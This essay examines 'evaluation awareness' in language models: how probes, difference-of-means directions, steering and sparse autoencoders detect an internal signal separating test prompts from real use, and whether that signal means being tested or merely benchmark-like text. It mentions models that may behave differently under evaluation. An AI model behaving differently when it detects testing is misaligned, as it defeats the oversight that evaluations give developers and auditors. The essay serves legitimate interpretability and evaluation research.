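# What a language model's evaluation-awareness representation is about: being tested, or prompts that look artificial

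## What the internal signal is and what it could be about

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish test prompts from those in ordinary use, and perhaps to behave differently on the two. This is a problem for testing because developers and outside auditors judge what a model can do, and how safely, largely by running it on prepared prompts. The results are informative only if the model would behave much the same outside the tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

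The difference can also show up inside a model whose output doesn't mention it. For example, someone gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published, a school science question: which gas do plants take from the air for photosynthesis, (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen or (D) helium? They record the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it starts its answer, and pass that state to a simple classifier, which labels it "evaluation". Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained classifiers of this kind on 1,076 benchmark items (multiple-choice questions and arithmetic word problems) and 1,076 messages that people had sent to a chatbot. One of them labelled 98.8% of the benchmark items and none of the chat messages as evaluation.

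That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the format of the items gives them away and makes near-perfect accuracy trivial. For that reason, Devbunova did not hold back data to check it. Still, the model's internal state does differ systematically between the two sets of prompts. The science question comes from a test, has four lettered options, and was not asked by someone who wanted to know about plants. The state could represent any of these facts, and they lead to different advice. Suppose an evaluator writes a more realistic test and the signal disappears. If the signal represents being tested, the model has, in whatever sense a model can, taken the test for real use. But the signal would also disappear if it represents lettered options and the new prompts have none, and then the evaluator has learned nothing more than that.

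### How researchers find the signal

A language model splits its input into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this Llama model. Each layer computes an adjustment to the vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens as well, and adds it on. The running total is the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer and token are the activations there. Researchers often take the activations at the last token of the prompt, a vector labeled h here, because only that position can draw on the whole text.

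A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and turns the sum into a probability:

P(evaluation | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of one half, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. The researcher labels a set of prompts, collects h for each, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model's own weights stay frozen, so the probe adds nothing to the model. The probe only finds a flat boundary in activation space with most of the test prompts on one side.

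Much of the work on evaluation awareness uses an even simpler recipe, the difference in means. Average h over the test prompts, average h over the ordinary prompts, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

v = (mean h over test prompts − mean h over ordinary prompts) / (length of that difference)

This v is a direction in activation space, and the product h·v measures how far a new prompt lies along it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 such directions, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, and compares them with random directions and with guessing from prompt length. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to other open models.

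The usual measure of such a direction is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn test prompt lies further along it than a randomly drawn ordinary prompt; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Heidari and colleagues obtained more than 0.7 at the best layer of each of six open-weight models, though the same method did worse than chance at several other layers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a peak of 0.86 across 35 models, with the best layer typically a little before the middle. These directions do separate test prompts from ordinary ones, but well short of perfectly when the prompts are harder to sort than Devbunova's two sets.

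The prompts that go into the averages vary from study to study. Heidari and colleagues used only sixteen pairs, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses 203 synthetic pairs. Devbunova contrasted benchmarks with chat logs. These methods therefore produce a family of evaluation directions, and only measurement can show whether they coincide in a given model. The wording of the contrast does not settle what a direction is about either. Prompts that announce an evaluator also differ from their partners in containing the word "evaluator", even though they seem to isolate testing most directly.

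Probes are passive. To find out whether a direction does any work in the model, researchers steer: during the computation they replace h with

h + αv

where the number α sets the size of the push and its sign sets which way it goes. Heidari and colleagues first stretched v to the average length of an activation vector, so that α = 1 means a push as large as a typical activation. Pushing several of their models towards the evaluation side made the output mention testing more often. Very large pushes break the model, and Qwen3-32B returned empty responses under some of them, so a change in behaviour under steering needs some care before anyone reads it as a change in what the model takes its situation to be.

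Sparse autoencoders work from the other end. Instead of starting with labelled prompts, researchers train a second network to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with almost every fᵢ equal to zero on any one input

Each dᵢ is a "feature", which a person names after looking at the texts on which fᵢ is large, choosing a name that fits them, such as "evaluation scenario". A probe's label also comes from a person, but is chosen before training. The dictionary has no natural size, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting "feature splitting", in which one broad feature turns into several narrow ones depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring either result.

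Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean several things. Devbunova uses it for an ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt and potentially adjust behaviour. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* defines it purely operationally, as information that distinguishes evaluation from deployment on a particular benchmark. Others count sentences in the output in which the model mentions a test, but Heidari and colleagues found that these sentences barely correlate, prompt by prompt, with the internal signal. Here, the evaluation-awareness representation, or the signal for short, is a state or direction in a model's activations that separates test-like prompts from ordinary use. This definition doesn't imply that the state is about evaluation or that it involves awareness.

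### The state and its content

Philosophers distinguish a representation from what it represents. Williams and colleagues recommend the same distinction to engineers, who use "feature" both for a direction inside a network and for the property of the input that the direction supposedly picks up, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is called the vehicle, and what it represents is called its content. Researchers can know a good deal about a vehicle (its layer, its direction, what happens when someone removes it) and still be quite wrong about its content.

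A representation's content determines when it is correct. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street as a cat. The paper is the target of your brain state, and "cat" is the state's content. The content doesn't fit the target, so you have misrepresented the paper. If the content had been "small pale thing moving near the ground", the same brain state would have been correct. In the case of the signal, the state is a high value along some direction, and the target is the current prompt. We can't say whether the signal is right or wrong on a given prompt until we know its content.

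None of this requires a view on whether language models have minds. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as being 60 degrees, though few people would say it has beliefs. Chalmers also distinguishes active concepts from a complete proposition. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, a model processing a newspaper article about school exams may well have something like the concept *test* active without representing the prompt itself as a test. Only a representation of the prompt as a test can be wrong about the prompt, and a probe that separates two sets of prompts has not necessarily found one.

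A probe finds information about a property in a model's activations, meaning that the activations statistically depend on the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property's label. High accuracy does not show that the model uses this information. The paper reviews experiments in which a probe recovered a property that was of no use for the task the model was trained on.

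*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortcomings of the loosest notion of representation, which counts a state as representing anything it statistically depends on. Under this notion, a state can't misrepresent anything. A person wearing glasses that flip the visual image reaches the wrong way, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, but their brain state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's. The notion also doesn't assign a state a single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture at the same time. Stricter notions also require that the information serve the system's goals in a format it can use, or that the system actually use it.

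Devbunova's two sets of prompts are an extreme case because three properties almost always occur together in them. Nearly every benchmark item has a rigid format, comes from someone who had no use for the answer itself, and serves to assess a model, while nearly every chat message has none of these properties. A state that carries information about one property therefore carries the same amount about the other two, and no improvement in the probe's accuracy could distinguish them. Landau and Keren (2026) make the general point in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, in response to claims that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. They argue that measures of correlation can show that two systems organise their inputs alike, but not what any state in either system is about.

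### From the decision to the activation

The properties that coincide in the benchmark pile sit at different places in a causal history. In the usual case it runs like this:

someone decides to test a model → someone writes or selects a prompt → the text has certain features → the text becomes tokens → the activation follows

Perception involves the same kind of chain. Landau and Keren trace it from a dog, through reflected light and an image on the retina, to brain activity, and ask why that activity should be about the dog rather than the light or the retinal image. Content about the later steps in the chain is proximal, and content about the earlier steps is distal. For a language model, proximal content concerns features of the text it receives, while distal content concerns where the text came from or what the answer is for.

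Three candidates for the signal's content go onto the chain as follows.

*Benchmark form* is the content that the prompt has the surface features of a benchmark item, such as lettered options or a fixed template. It is proximal and belongs to the third link. Anyone who can read the prompt can check whether it has these features without knowing who sent it or why.

The content *constructed scenario* means that someone made the situation up rather than taking it from real use. It belongs to the second link, writing or selecting the prompt. For example, a prompt writer constructs a scenario by composing a story about a firm and its corrupt director, but not by copying a customer's actual complaint out of a log.

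The content *being tested* is that someone will use the model's answer to assess the model. That assessment happens after the activation. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, observe that theories which derive content from causes rule out contents about the future, since a later event cannot cause an earlier state. The decision to test can be a cause of the activation, because it leads to the prompt as well as to the later grading. The decision and the grading usually occur together, but an evaluator may lose interest and never score the answers, or a company may go back over a month of ordinary conversations and grade the model on them. In the company's case, no plan to assess the model played any part in producing the prompts, so on a purely causal theory the signal could hardly be about the assessment.

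People who suspect that the signal has little to do with testing often say that the model is merely picking up on artificial prompts. "Artificial" can mean two things here, which people confuse. The first is *constructed scenario*, which depends on how the prompt came about. Suppose an office worker asks a company's mail assistant to summarise a thread in which a director admits to fraud, and a researcher who has never heard of the company invents the same thread word for word. The texts are identical, but only the researcher's is a constructed scenario, so this content is also distal. The second is *looks contrived*, which means that the text has marks typical of invented situations, such as implausibly convenient evidence or a dilemma set out too neatly. This content is proximal, because it concerns the text itself, as benchmark form does, and a genuine prompt can also look contrived.

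### Distance and property

Whether the signal is about artificial prompts or about being tested is really two questions. The first is how far back along the causal chain the signal's content reaches, whether only to the text or to the circumstances that produced it. Philosophers call this the distality problem, or the horizontal problem. The second, called the vertical problem, is which property the signal represents once that distance is fixed.

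Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, explains the difference between horizontal and vertical problems with a toad. Certain cells in a toad's midbrain fire when a worm crawls past. Whether the firing is about the worm or a worm-shaped image on the retina is a horizontal problem, because it concerns which object the state represents. If the object is agreed to be the worm, there is still a vertical problem about which property the state represents, such as "small elongated object moving lengthwise" or "something to eat". In a prompt, lettered options belong to the text, while being made up and serving as a test both belong to the episode in which someone produced the text for some purpose. By Garson's distinction, then, it is a horizontal question whether the representation is about *benchmark form* or about one of the other two candidates, *constructed scenario* and *being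 tested*. The choice between those two is mainly a vertical question.

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, sort candidates differently. Their horizontal chain is a series of causes, and their vertical chain is a series of logical relations, running from stronger claims to weaker ones. On their account, the decision to test comes earlier in the horizontal chain than the writing of the prompt, so even the choice between *being tested* and *constructed scenario* would be partly horizontal. Their vertical chain also adds two candidates. The weaker is "constructed or a test", which is true of everything outside ordinary, unmonitored use. The stronger is "constructed in order to test", which is false of the novelist's prompts and of real messages replayed by an evaluator. The weaker content is a disjunction of the kind that made Fodor, a philosopher of mind, doubt whether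 causal theories can allow for error at all.

Keeping the two questions apart changes what we can conclude from an experiment. If the signal responded to invented office dramas with no benchmark formatting, that would count against *benchmark form*. It would not show whether the content is *constructed scenario* or *being tested*, because office dramas in a safety test are both. Nor would it establish that the content is distal, since the signal may be responding to a turn of phrase or plot that the dramas share. Devbunova also found that the classifier flags most genuine user requests once they are rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. That finding bears on the horizontal question for that classifier, but hardly at all on the vertical one.

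### Four cases

Because the three candidates are all true of an ordinary benchmark item, the cases worth looking at are those in which they part ways.

| Prompt | Benchmark form | Constructed scenario | Being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark item, for comparison | true | true | true |
| Test built from real user messages | false | false | true |
| Student pastes in an exam question | true | false | false |
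| Novelist's contrived scenario | false | true | false |
| Identical prompts: a user's own message | false | false | false |
| Identical prompts: an evaluator's copy of it | false | false | true |

In the test built from real messages, an evaluator takes requests that people once sent to a chatbot, sends them unaltered to a new model and grades the replies. The requests look ordinary and nobody made them up, but they are now used to assess the model. If the signal doesn't activate on them, that is an error on the reading *being tested* but correct on the other two readings.

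The student pastes in the photosynthesis question, with its answer options, the night before an exam. The prompt has the form of a benchmark question, but the scenario is not constructed. Although somebody wrote the question for an exam, the student is asking because they need the answer. The model is not being tested either, since the exam will assess the student. If the signal is high here, the verdicts reverse. It is a false alarm on the readings *being tested* and *constructed scenario*, and a correct response on *benchmark form*. This row and the comparison row can contain exactly the same text, which also shows that *constructed scenario* concerns the prompt's origin.

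The novelist is writing a book about a shipping company and sends the model a long message casting it as the company's mail assistant, with letters that prove a fraud, to see what such an assistant might reply. The novelist really wants help, but the situation in the prompt is invented rather than taken from a company's actual use of an assistant. No one will grade the reply, though the novelist may use it in the book. This row is the most useful for the vertical question because it separates *constructed scenario* from *being tested*, which the usual safety test combines. It is also the hardest to interpret in practice, since a novelist's scenario and a safety researcher's may share many textual quirks, and a high signal on both could be a response to prompts that *look contrived*.

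Finally, a job-seeker asks the model to shorten a cover letter. An evaluator later takes the message from a log, sends it to the same model with the same surrounding text, and scores the result. The two occasions differ only in what the answer is for.

The model's activations at the end of the prompt cannot reflect that difference, because they depend only on the tokens and the model's weights. Anything else that reaches a text-only model, such as a developer's standing instructions or the output of a tool, also arrives as tokens, and by assumption all of those match. The vector h is therefore the same on Monday and on Friday, apart from rounding noise in the hardware. In probability terms, the text screens off the purpose from the activation, which means that once the text is given, knowing whether it is a test does not change the probability of any activation.

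If the signal is about *being tested*, it is therefore wrong on one of the two days. If it is high on both, it raises a false alarm on Monday, and if it is low on both, it misses Friday's test. This error shows that the signal isn't about testing only if we also assume that a state is never about something that can be absent when the state occurs. Roche and Sober state a theory of this form in *Disjunction and Distality*, on which the content of a state is whatever has probability 1 given the state. Their theory would rule out *being tested* for every text-only model in which the signal can be high on a prompt like this one, regardless of how the model was trained or what the signal went on to do. It would rule out *constructed scenario* for the same reason, given the office thread and its invented twin.

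No plausible theory of content can require a signal to be infallible, because that would rule out far too much. A fox far enough away can produce the same image on the retina as a dog, so on such a theory nobody's perceptual state would ever be about dogs. Roche and Sober say that any theory that makes misrepresentation impossible "has gone too far". The same objection applies to language models, because a prompt used in a test can be identical to one from real use.

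*Benchmark form* avoids the difficulty, because identical texts either all have lettered options or all lack them. But this isn't evidence that it is the right content. If freedom from error were evidence of that, the best candidate would be "a text has arrived that produces this activation", which can't be false but is uninformative.

The identical prompts also set a minimum error rate for any signal about testing. Suppose a text reaches the model many times and a share p of those arrivals are tests. A signal that depends only on the text must be high every time or low every time, so its error rate is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. For an item from a well-known benchmark, p may be close to 1, and a high signal will seldom be wrong. For a real message that an evaluator replays once among a thousand ordinary arrivals, p is about 0.001. The most accurate signal stays low on that message,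 so it misses the test every time the evaluator runs it. An evaluator should therefore expect a low signal on a test made of real messages even if the signal is about being tested, and observing one is not yet evidence that the signal is about one thing rather than another.

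## False alarms and the disjunction problem

When a student pastes in an old exam question and the signal goes high, researchers would normally count a false positive, which assumes that the signal is about tests. On the simplest causal theory of content, a signal is about whatever causes it, so its response to the student's question can't be an error.

Fodor calls this theory the "crude causal theory" in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Cummins, in *Covariance II*, splits it into the claims that a single occurrence of a symbol denotes whatever caused it, and that the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Horses reliably cause a certain state in your head, so that state means *horse*. If you see a cow in the dark and the same state occurs, you seem to have mistaken the cow for a horse. But cows in the dark reliably cause the state too, so by the theory it meant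 *horse or cow in the dark* all along, and you made no mistake. A theorist can redescribe every apparent error this way. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem, and it goes back to Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts thoughts with smoke in an unspoiled forest. The smoke means fire only in the sense that where there is smoke, there was a fire. A causal theory has to explain how that kind of connection can produce thoughts that can be false.

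For the evaluation-awareness representation, the argument runs as follows.

1. A state means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Tests reliably cause a high signal.
3. Exam questions that students paste in also reliably cause a high signal.
4. So a high signal means "this is a test or a test-looking prompt".
5. A pasted exam question is a test-looking prompt.
6. So the signal is never wrong about pasted exam questions.

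Premise 3 is an empirical claim. It is plausible for the model Devbunova studied, since the classifier flags most genuine requests once they have a multiple-choice format. Someone might object that an occasional false alarm isn't a *reliable* effect. Cummins answers that a cause becomes reliable once you describe the situation in enough detail, since the state did occur in exactly that situation. This can sound like a trick when applied to people, but it is close to literally true of a language model, because the weights are frozen and the same text will produce the same activation again.

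Premise 1 rules out misses as well. Fodor's formulation requires that "all and only" instances of a property cause the symbol. Cummins explains that without the "all", if some cats never cause the cat state, a causal theorist has no reason to say that it means *cat* and not just *cat of the sort that causes this state*. By the same reasoning, if the signal stays low on a test built from real user messages, then the signal means only the tests that raise it, and the low signal isn't a miss. An evaluator who reports a false-positive rate and a miss rate has therefore rejected premise 1 and needs some other account of which causes count.

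### Correlations and truth probes

Landau and Keren apply the problem to machine learning with a similar case, in which poor lighting makes a horse trigger the activation that dogs usually trigger. A theorist has to explain why that activation represents a dog, and not a horse or a dog-under-ideal-conditions. The evidence they criticise comes from kernel alignment, a measure of whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Two models could group inputs identically whether both represent dogs or both represent dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses. Similarly, if the evaluation directions of dozens of models all place exam questions on one side and chat messages on the other, that sorting fits the disjunctive content as well as it fits *being tested*.

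Landau and Keren also discuss a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and target properties grows with model size. Many of the reported alignment effects disappeared once they corrected for this. Researchers who compute hundreds of evaluation directions and report the best layer run a related risk, which they can reduce by checking the direction on fresh prompts. But fresh prompts from the same two sets don't address the disjunction problem, because benchmark items tend to look like benchmark items, and that correlation persists however many the researcher collects.

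A well-known case of this kind involves probes for truth. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on activations from LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, using six sets of true and false statements. The probes were between 72.2% and 97.3% accurate. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, for some probes to below chance, and adding other negated examples to the training data did not fix this. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the original statements. If that feature were, for example, "mentions things that often occur together", the probes would correctly separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" but would wrongly label "Paris is not in France" as true.

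This result came from one early model, and later results differed. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found two relevant directions in several newer models. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, while the other also separates them but reverses their order under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, which would explain why such probes fail on negated statements.

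Yetman replies to Levinstein and Herrmann that probes remain useful even when they detect only a correlate of truth. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, perhaps indirectly, while the failure of every probe is some evidence that they carry information about neither truth nor its correlates. Yetman compares this to cells in the primary visual cortex. Their firing directly indicates patterns on the retina, but the brain processes it as information about objects. I think this is right about information, but the comparison works only because of what the rest of the brain does with the firing. Yetman accepts this, since Yetman's account also requires a state that represents a feature to play a causal role in robust behaviour related to that feature.

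The truth case differs from the evaluation-awareness signal in one important respect. Researchers could separate truth from its correlate within the text by writing sentences that use negation. They can separate *being tested* from lettered options in the same way, and from any other textual feature they think of, but not from the text as a whole, because every test reaches the model as text.

### The learning period

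Several theories retain the idea that causes fix content but restrict which causes count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none is generally accepted. In the discussion under Gualtiero Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argued that none of the existing accounts picks out contents as finely as mental representation requires.

Dretske's answer, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), keeps the condition that what a state represents must have probability 1 given the state. Applied at all times, this condition would rule out error, but as Cummins explains, Dretske applies it only during a learning period. While someone is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that only real dogs, in good light, produce the state, and the learner comes to rely on it as a sign of dogs. Afterwards, a fox may produce the state, and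 the learner then mistakes the fox for a dog.

Fodor objects that the training fits *dog or fox* as well as it fits *dog*. Suppose the learner meets a fox after training ends, and the state occurs. Had the same fox appeared during training, the state would have occurred then too, and it was only by chance that no fox appeared. If the state means *dog* because the teacher meant to teach *dog*, then its content comes from the teacher's intention, which already has content, whereas the theory was supposed to explain that content by the training.

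The objection is more serious for the signal than for the dogs. With the dogs, the awkward case is hypothetical because the teacher kept foxes away. But developers train language models on web pages that include plenty of quizzes and past papers people posted for other people, so text of the awkward kind very probably occurred during training. If it raised the signal there, then P(test | high signal) was below 1 throughout the learning period, and Dretske's condition never held for *being tested*. There is also usually no teacher to appeal to, because ordinary training text doesn't come with labels for "test" and "real use".

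Devbunova's labels don't settle what the language model's own state is about, because Devbunova used them to train only the classifier. They settle only what the classifier's output means, as a convention settles what "%" means.

Fodor also objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. A language model's developer stops changing the weights on a definite date, but it is unclear which stage of training counts. A model like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has been through at least two, first learning to predict text and then learning to follow instructions, and its users can train it further. Models also pick up new patterns from prompts while their weights are frozen, and if that counts as learning, it resumes with each new prompt. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty examples pairing colour codes with systematically shifted colour names.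 On codes from another part of the spectrum, the right name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time, against 13% when the pairings were random.

Prinz tried to avoid the question by appealing to the *first* cause of a concept instead of a whole period. On this theory, a concept means Xs if Xs cause it across nearby possible situations and an X caused it originally. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, objects that the first cause may be a look-alike. If someone's first "crocodile" was a caiman, they would be wrong every time they later applied the concept to a crocodile. The meaning more plausibly shifts gradually, but a theory built on first causes can't allow that. Suppose a direction in a model first formed in response to quiz pages, and many graded tasks in later training also activated it. On Prinz's theory, the direction would permanently represent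 quiz pages. A theory that allows gradual change could let the content shift towards testing, but it would need an account of what causes the shift. If the number of later causes were enough, the disjunction problem would return.

### Ideal conditions for a reader of text

Stampe, whose 1977 paper started much of this literature, appealed to normal conditions. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived twelve years, provided the weather was normal, since a very bad year may leave no ring. Similarly, a state means *dog* if only dogs would cause it in good light, at close range and with nothing in the way. According to Cummins, Fodor briefly favoured a version of this view.

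We have a rough idea of what good conditions are for vision. For a text-only model, the obvious candidates are a complete prompt, no steering of the model, and a language it has learned well. All three can hold when the student pastes in the photosynthesis question, yet the signal is still high. They also hold for both copies of the job-seeker's cover letter, so improving the reading conditions will not separate the evaluator's copy from the original.

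One could go further and require that the prompt truthfully state who sent it and why. A model might well then have a high signal on tests and a low one on students' questions. But the reason to choose this condition is that it makes testing easy to detect, which matters if the signal is about testing. Someone who favours *benchmark form* would ask only for clean formatting, and someone who favours *constructed scenario* would ask for a truthful note about whether the events took place. Choosing the ideal conditions therefore requires first choosing what the signal is about. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian doubts more generally that information-based theories can explain meaning in non-mental terms.

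Two further objections from Fodor apply even if everyone agrees on the conditions. First, the signal might mean *test whose purpose the prompt states* rather than *test*, because the statement helps cause the signal. Second, the signal could mean one thing when the prompt states its purpose and something else, such as *test or exam question*, when it doesn't. Most prompts don't state their purpose, including nearly all of those for which an evaluator wants to know what the signal means.

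Adding a true statement of where each prompt came from would still be a good experiment. If the signal stayed high on prompts with lettered options despite this information, the representation would seem much less likely to be about *being tested*. But the theory of ideal conditions doesn't explain why that result should settle what the representation is about.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, from *Psychosemantics* and *A Theory of Content* (1990), turns on which causal links depend on which. Cows in the dark cause the horse state only because horses do, and the reverse isn't true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory in three conditions. A state means X if:

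1. it is a law that Xs cause the state;
2. for anything else, Y, that actually causes the state, Ys cause it only because Xs do, while Xs would cause it even if Ys did not;
3. this dependence holds at a given time, so that breaking the X link would break the Y link at once.

The third condition excludes dependence that is merely historical. Pavlov's dog salivates at the bell only because it once salivated at food, but salivating at the bell isn't a false thought about food.

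Let X be tests and Y be pasted exam questions. The theory then requires that pasted questions would not raise the signal if tests didn't, and that tests would still raise it if pasted questions didn't. Both raise the signal through test-like text, so the causal chain can be broken in three places: between tests and the text, between pasted questions and the text, or between the text and the signal.

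| Change | Tests raise the signal | Pasted exam questions raise it | Test-like text raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | yes | yes | yes |
| Developers retrain the model to ignore test-like text | no | no | no |
| Evaluators disguise all tests as ordinary chat | no | yes | yes |
| Students reword their questions as ordinary chat | yes | no | yes |

The first claim is true if developers retrain the model and false if evaluators disguise their tests. The second is true if students reword their questions and false if developers retrain the model. The asymmetry holds only if you imagine retraining when you assess the first claim and rewording when you assess the second. Cummins makes this objection about mice and shrews, and admits to having no decisive argument against stipulating a different rule for each claim. But it is hard to believe that a state is about mice *because* of such a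 stipulation.

A defender might prefer a different change, in which the model gets better at telling the two apart, so its signal stops responding to students' questions but keeps responding to tests. This suggests that the tests were primary. However, developers could equally train the signal to respond only to lettered options, and calling the first change an improvement assumes that the signal was for tests. No such training is possible for the two copies of the cover letter, which resemble jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. Whatever breaks one mineral's link to the jade concept also breaks the other's, so the dependence is symmetrical and the theory assigns neither as the content.

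The table's last column is a bigger problem for Fodor's theory. Breaking the link from test-like text to the signal always breaks the link from tests to the signal, but disguising the tests leaves the text link intact. So the test link depends on the text link and not the other way round. Fodor meant his theory to assign contents like *horse*, but in this simple chain it assigns the signal the content *benchmark form*.

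Steering is a problem even for that result. Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that a microelectrode could directly produce almost any brain state, whether or not dogs, horses or anything else also produced it. Researchers routinely do the equivalent with language models. Steering can raise the signal on any prompt, whether or not tests or lettered options also raise it, so condition 2 fails for every candidate. Fodor could count only causes that arrive through the prompt, but he would need to justify that restriction without referring to what the signal is about.

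Fodor replied to the worry about nearer causes that they form an open-ended set. A cow can look, sound or otherwise be detected in endless ways, and people keep learning new ones. No single appearance is indispensable, and an endless list of appearances isn't a plausible meaning for a simple symbol. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute both reasons Fodor gave for denying that his theory leads to proximal content. The reply also creates a problem for the theory. If cows cause the state by many independent routes, breaking the general link from cows leaves the link from each particular appearance in place. Those links then don't depend on the link from cows, so condition 2 fails again and the state has no content under the theory.

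The reply is weaker still for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are about 10^5000 possible prompts, and the frozen weights fix which of them raise the signal. Telling the model in the prompt that some code word marks a test doesn't add to that set, because the instruction is part of the prompt.

Whether the members of the set share a textual property matters more than how many there are. If nearly all of them have lettered options or follow one of a few fixed templates, *benchmark form* is a short and adequate description, and Fodor's reply does not apply. Devbunova's classifier looks close to this case. If the signal also rises on office dramas, coding tasks and plain announcements of an evaluation, which share no format, a proximal content looks more like an arbitrary list, and the reply has some force. Even then, "text of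 the kind that usually occurs in tests" would cover the whole list, and would still describe a property of the text.

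## The distality problem and how far content reaches

When T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain fire in response to a passing worm, the toad usually snaps at it. Most philosophers who discuss the case want to say that this activity is about the worm, or at least about something in front of the toad. But the worm-shaped image on the retina causes the activity just as reliably as the worm does, and is a more immediate cause. These philosophers therefore need to explain why the activity isn't about the image.

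Garson points out that giving up the crude causal theory doesn't remove the difficulty. The philosopher Karen Neander held that T5(2) activity is about whatever the toad's visual system has the function of responding to. That system has the function of responding to worms, but also to worm-shaped images, because it responds to worms by responding to the images.

We might accept that a toad's representations are about images, but we could hardly accept this for every perceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a chair across the room and walks over to sit on it. This would be odd if they had represented only a pattern of firing in their retinas. Roche and Sober allow that some beliefs are about retinal states, but they reject any theory on which beliefs are never about events in the external world.

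For a language model, let T be the fact that someone chose a prompt as a test, F the prompt's test-like form, and R the signal:

T → F → R

For a language model, the text takes the place of the retinal image. Hardly anyone thinks that toads represent their own retinas, so intuition strongly favours the view that the toad's state is about the worm. But people read and talk about text, and a language model could hardly do its work without representing it, so it would be entirely sensible for a model to have a state about lettered options. Intuition therefore gives much less support to the view that the model's state is about *being tested*.

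### Why the best correlation favours the text

A natural proposal is that a state is about whatever it correlates with best. Mutual information measures correlation in bits: I(X;Y) is how much learning X reduces your uncertainty about Y, on average. If T affects R only through F, then

I(T;R) = I(F;R) − I(F;R | T)

The last term is the information the form carries about the signal when you already know whether the prompt is a test. It is never negative, so I(T;R) is at most I(F;R), which is the data-processing inequality. Each step in a chain can lose information about the chain's start, and later steps can't restore it.

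Suppose half of all prompts are tests, form matches test status 90% of the time, and the signal matches form 95% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. The signal then matches test status whenever both links are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time. For two yes-or-no variables that are each "yes" half the time and disagree a share e of the time, the mutual information is 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). So:

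I(F;R) = 1 − H(0.05) ≈ 0.71 bits

I(T;R) = 1 − H(0.14) ≈ 0.42 bits

By the best-correlation rule, the signal is about benchmark form. If the signal matched form perfectly, its correlation with form would rise to 1 and its correlation with test status to 0.53, which would widen the gap. The two candidates would tie only if form matched test status perfectly.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, call this the wrong distality attribution problem. They distinguish it from indeterminacy, where a theory doesn't settle which of several contents is right. Here the theory assigns a definite content, but at the wrong distance. Their example is a network in the brain's fusiform face area that fires when a face is present. If the network correlates well with faces, it will normally correlate even better with earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays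 visual signals, so on these theories it represents that activity rather than the face.

The counterpart in a language model is the layer below. Its activations across all tokens completely determine the signal, as does the full text, so both have the highest possible mutual information with it. Eliasmith, one of the theorists Artiga and Sebastián criticize, proposed excluding any candidate that the system's own computations link to the state. This would exclude the lower layer but not the text. Artiga and Sebastián object that, for the face network, it similarly leaves photons and "face-looking things" as candidates. They add that it wrongly stops brain states from ever representing other brain states.

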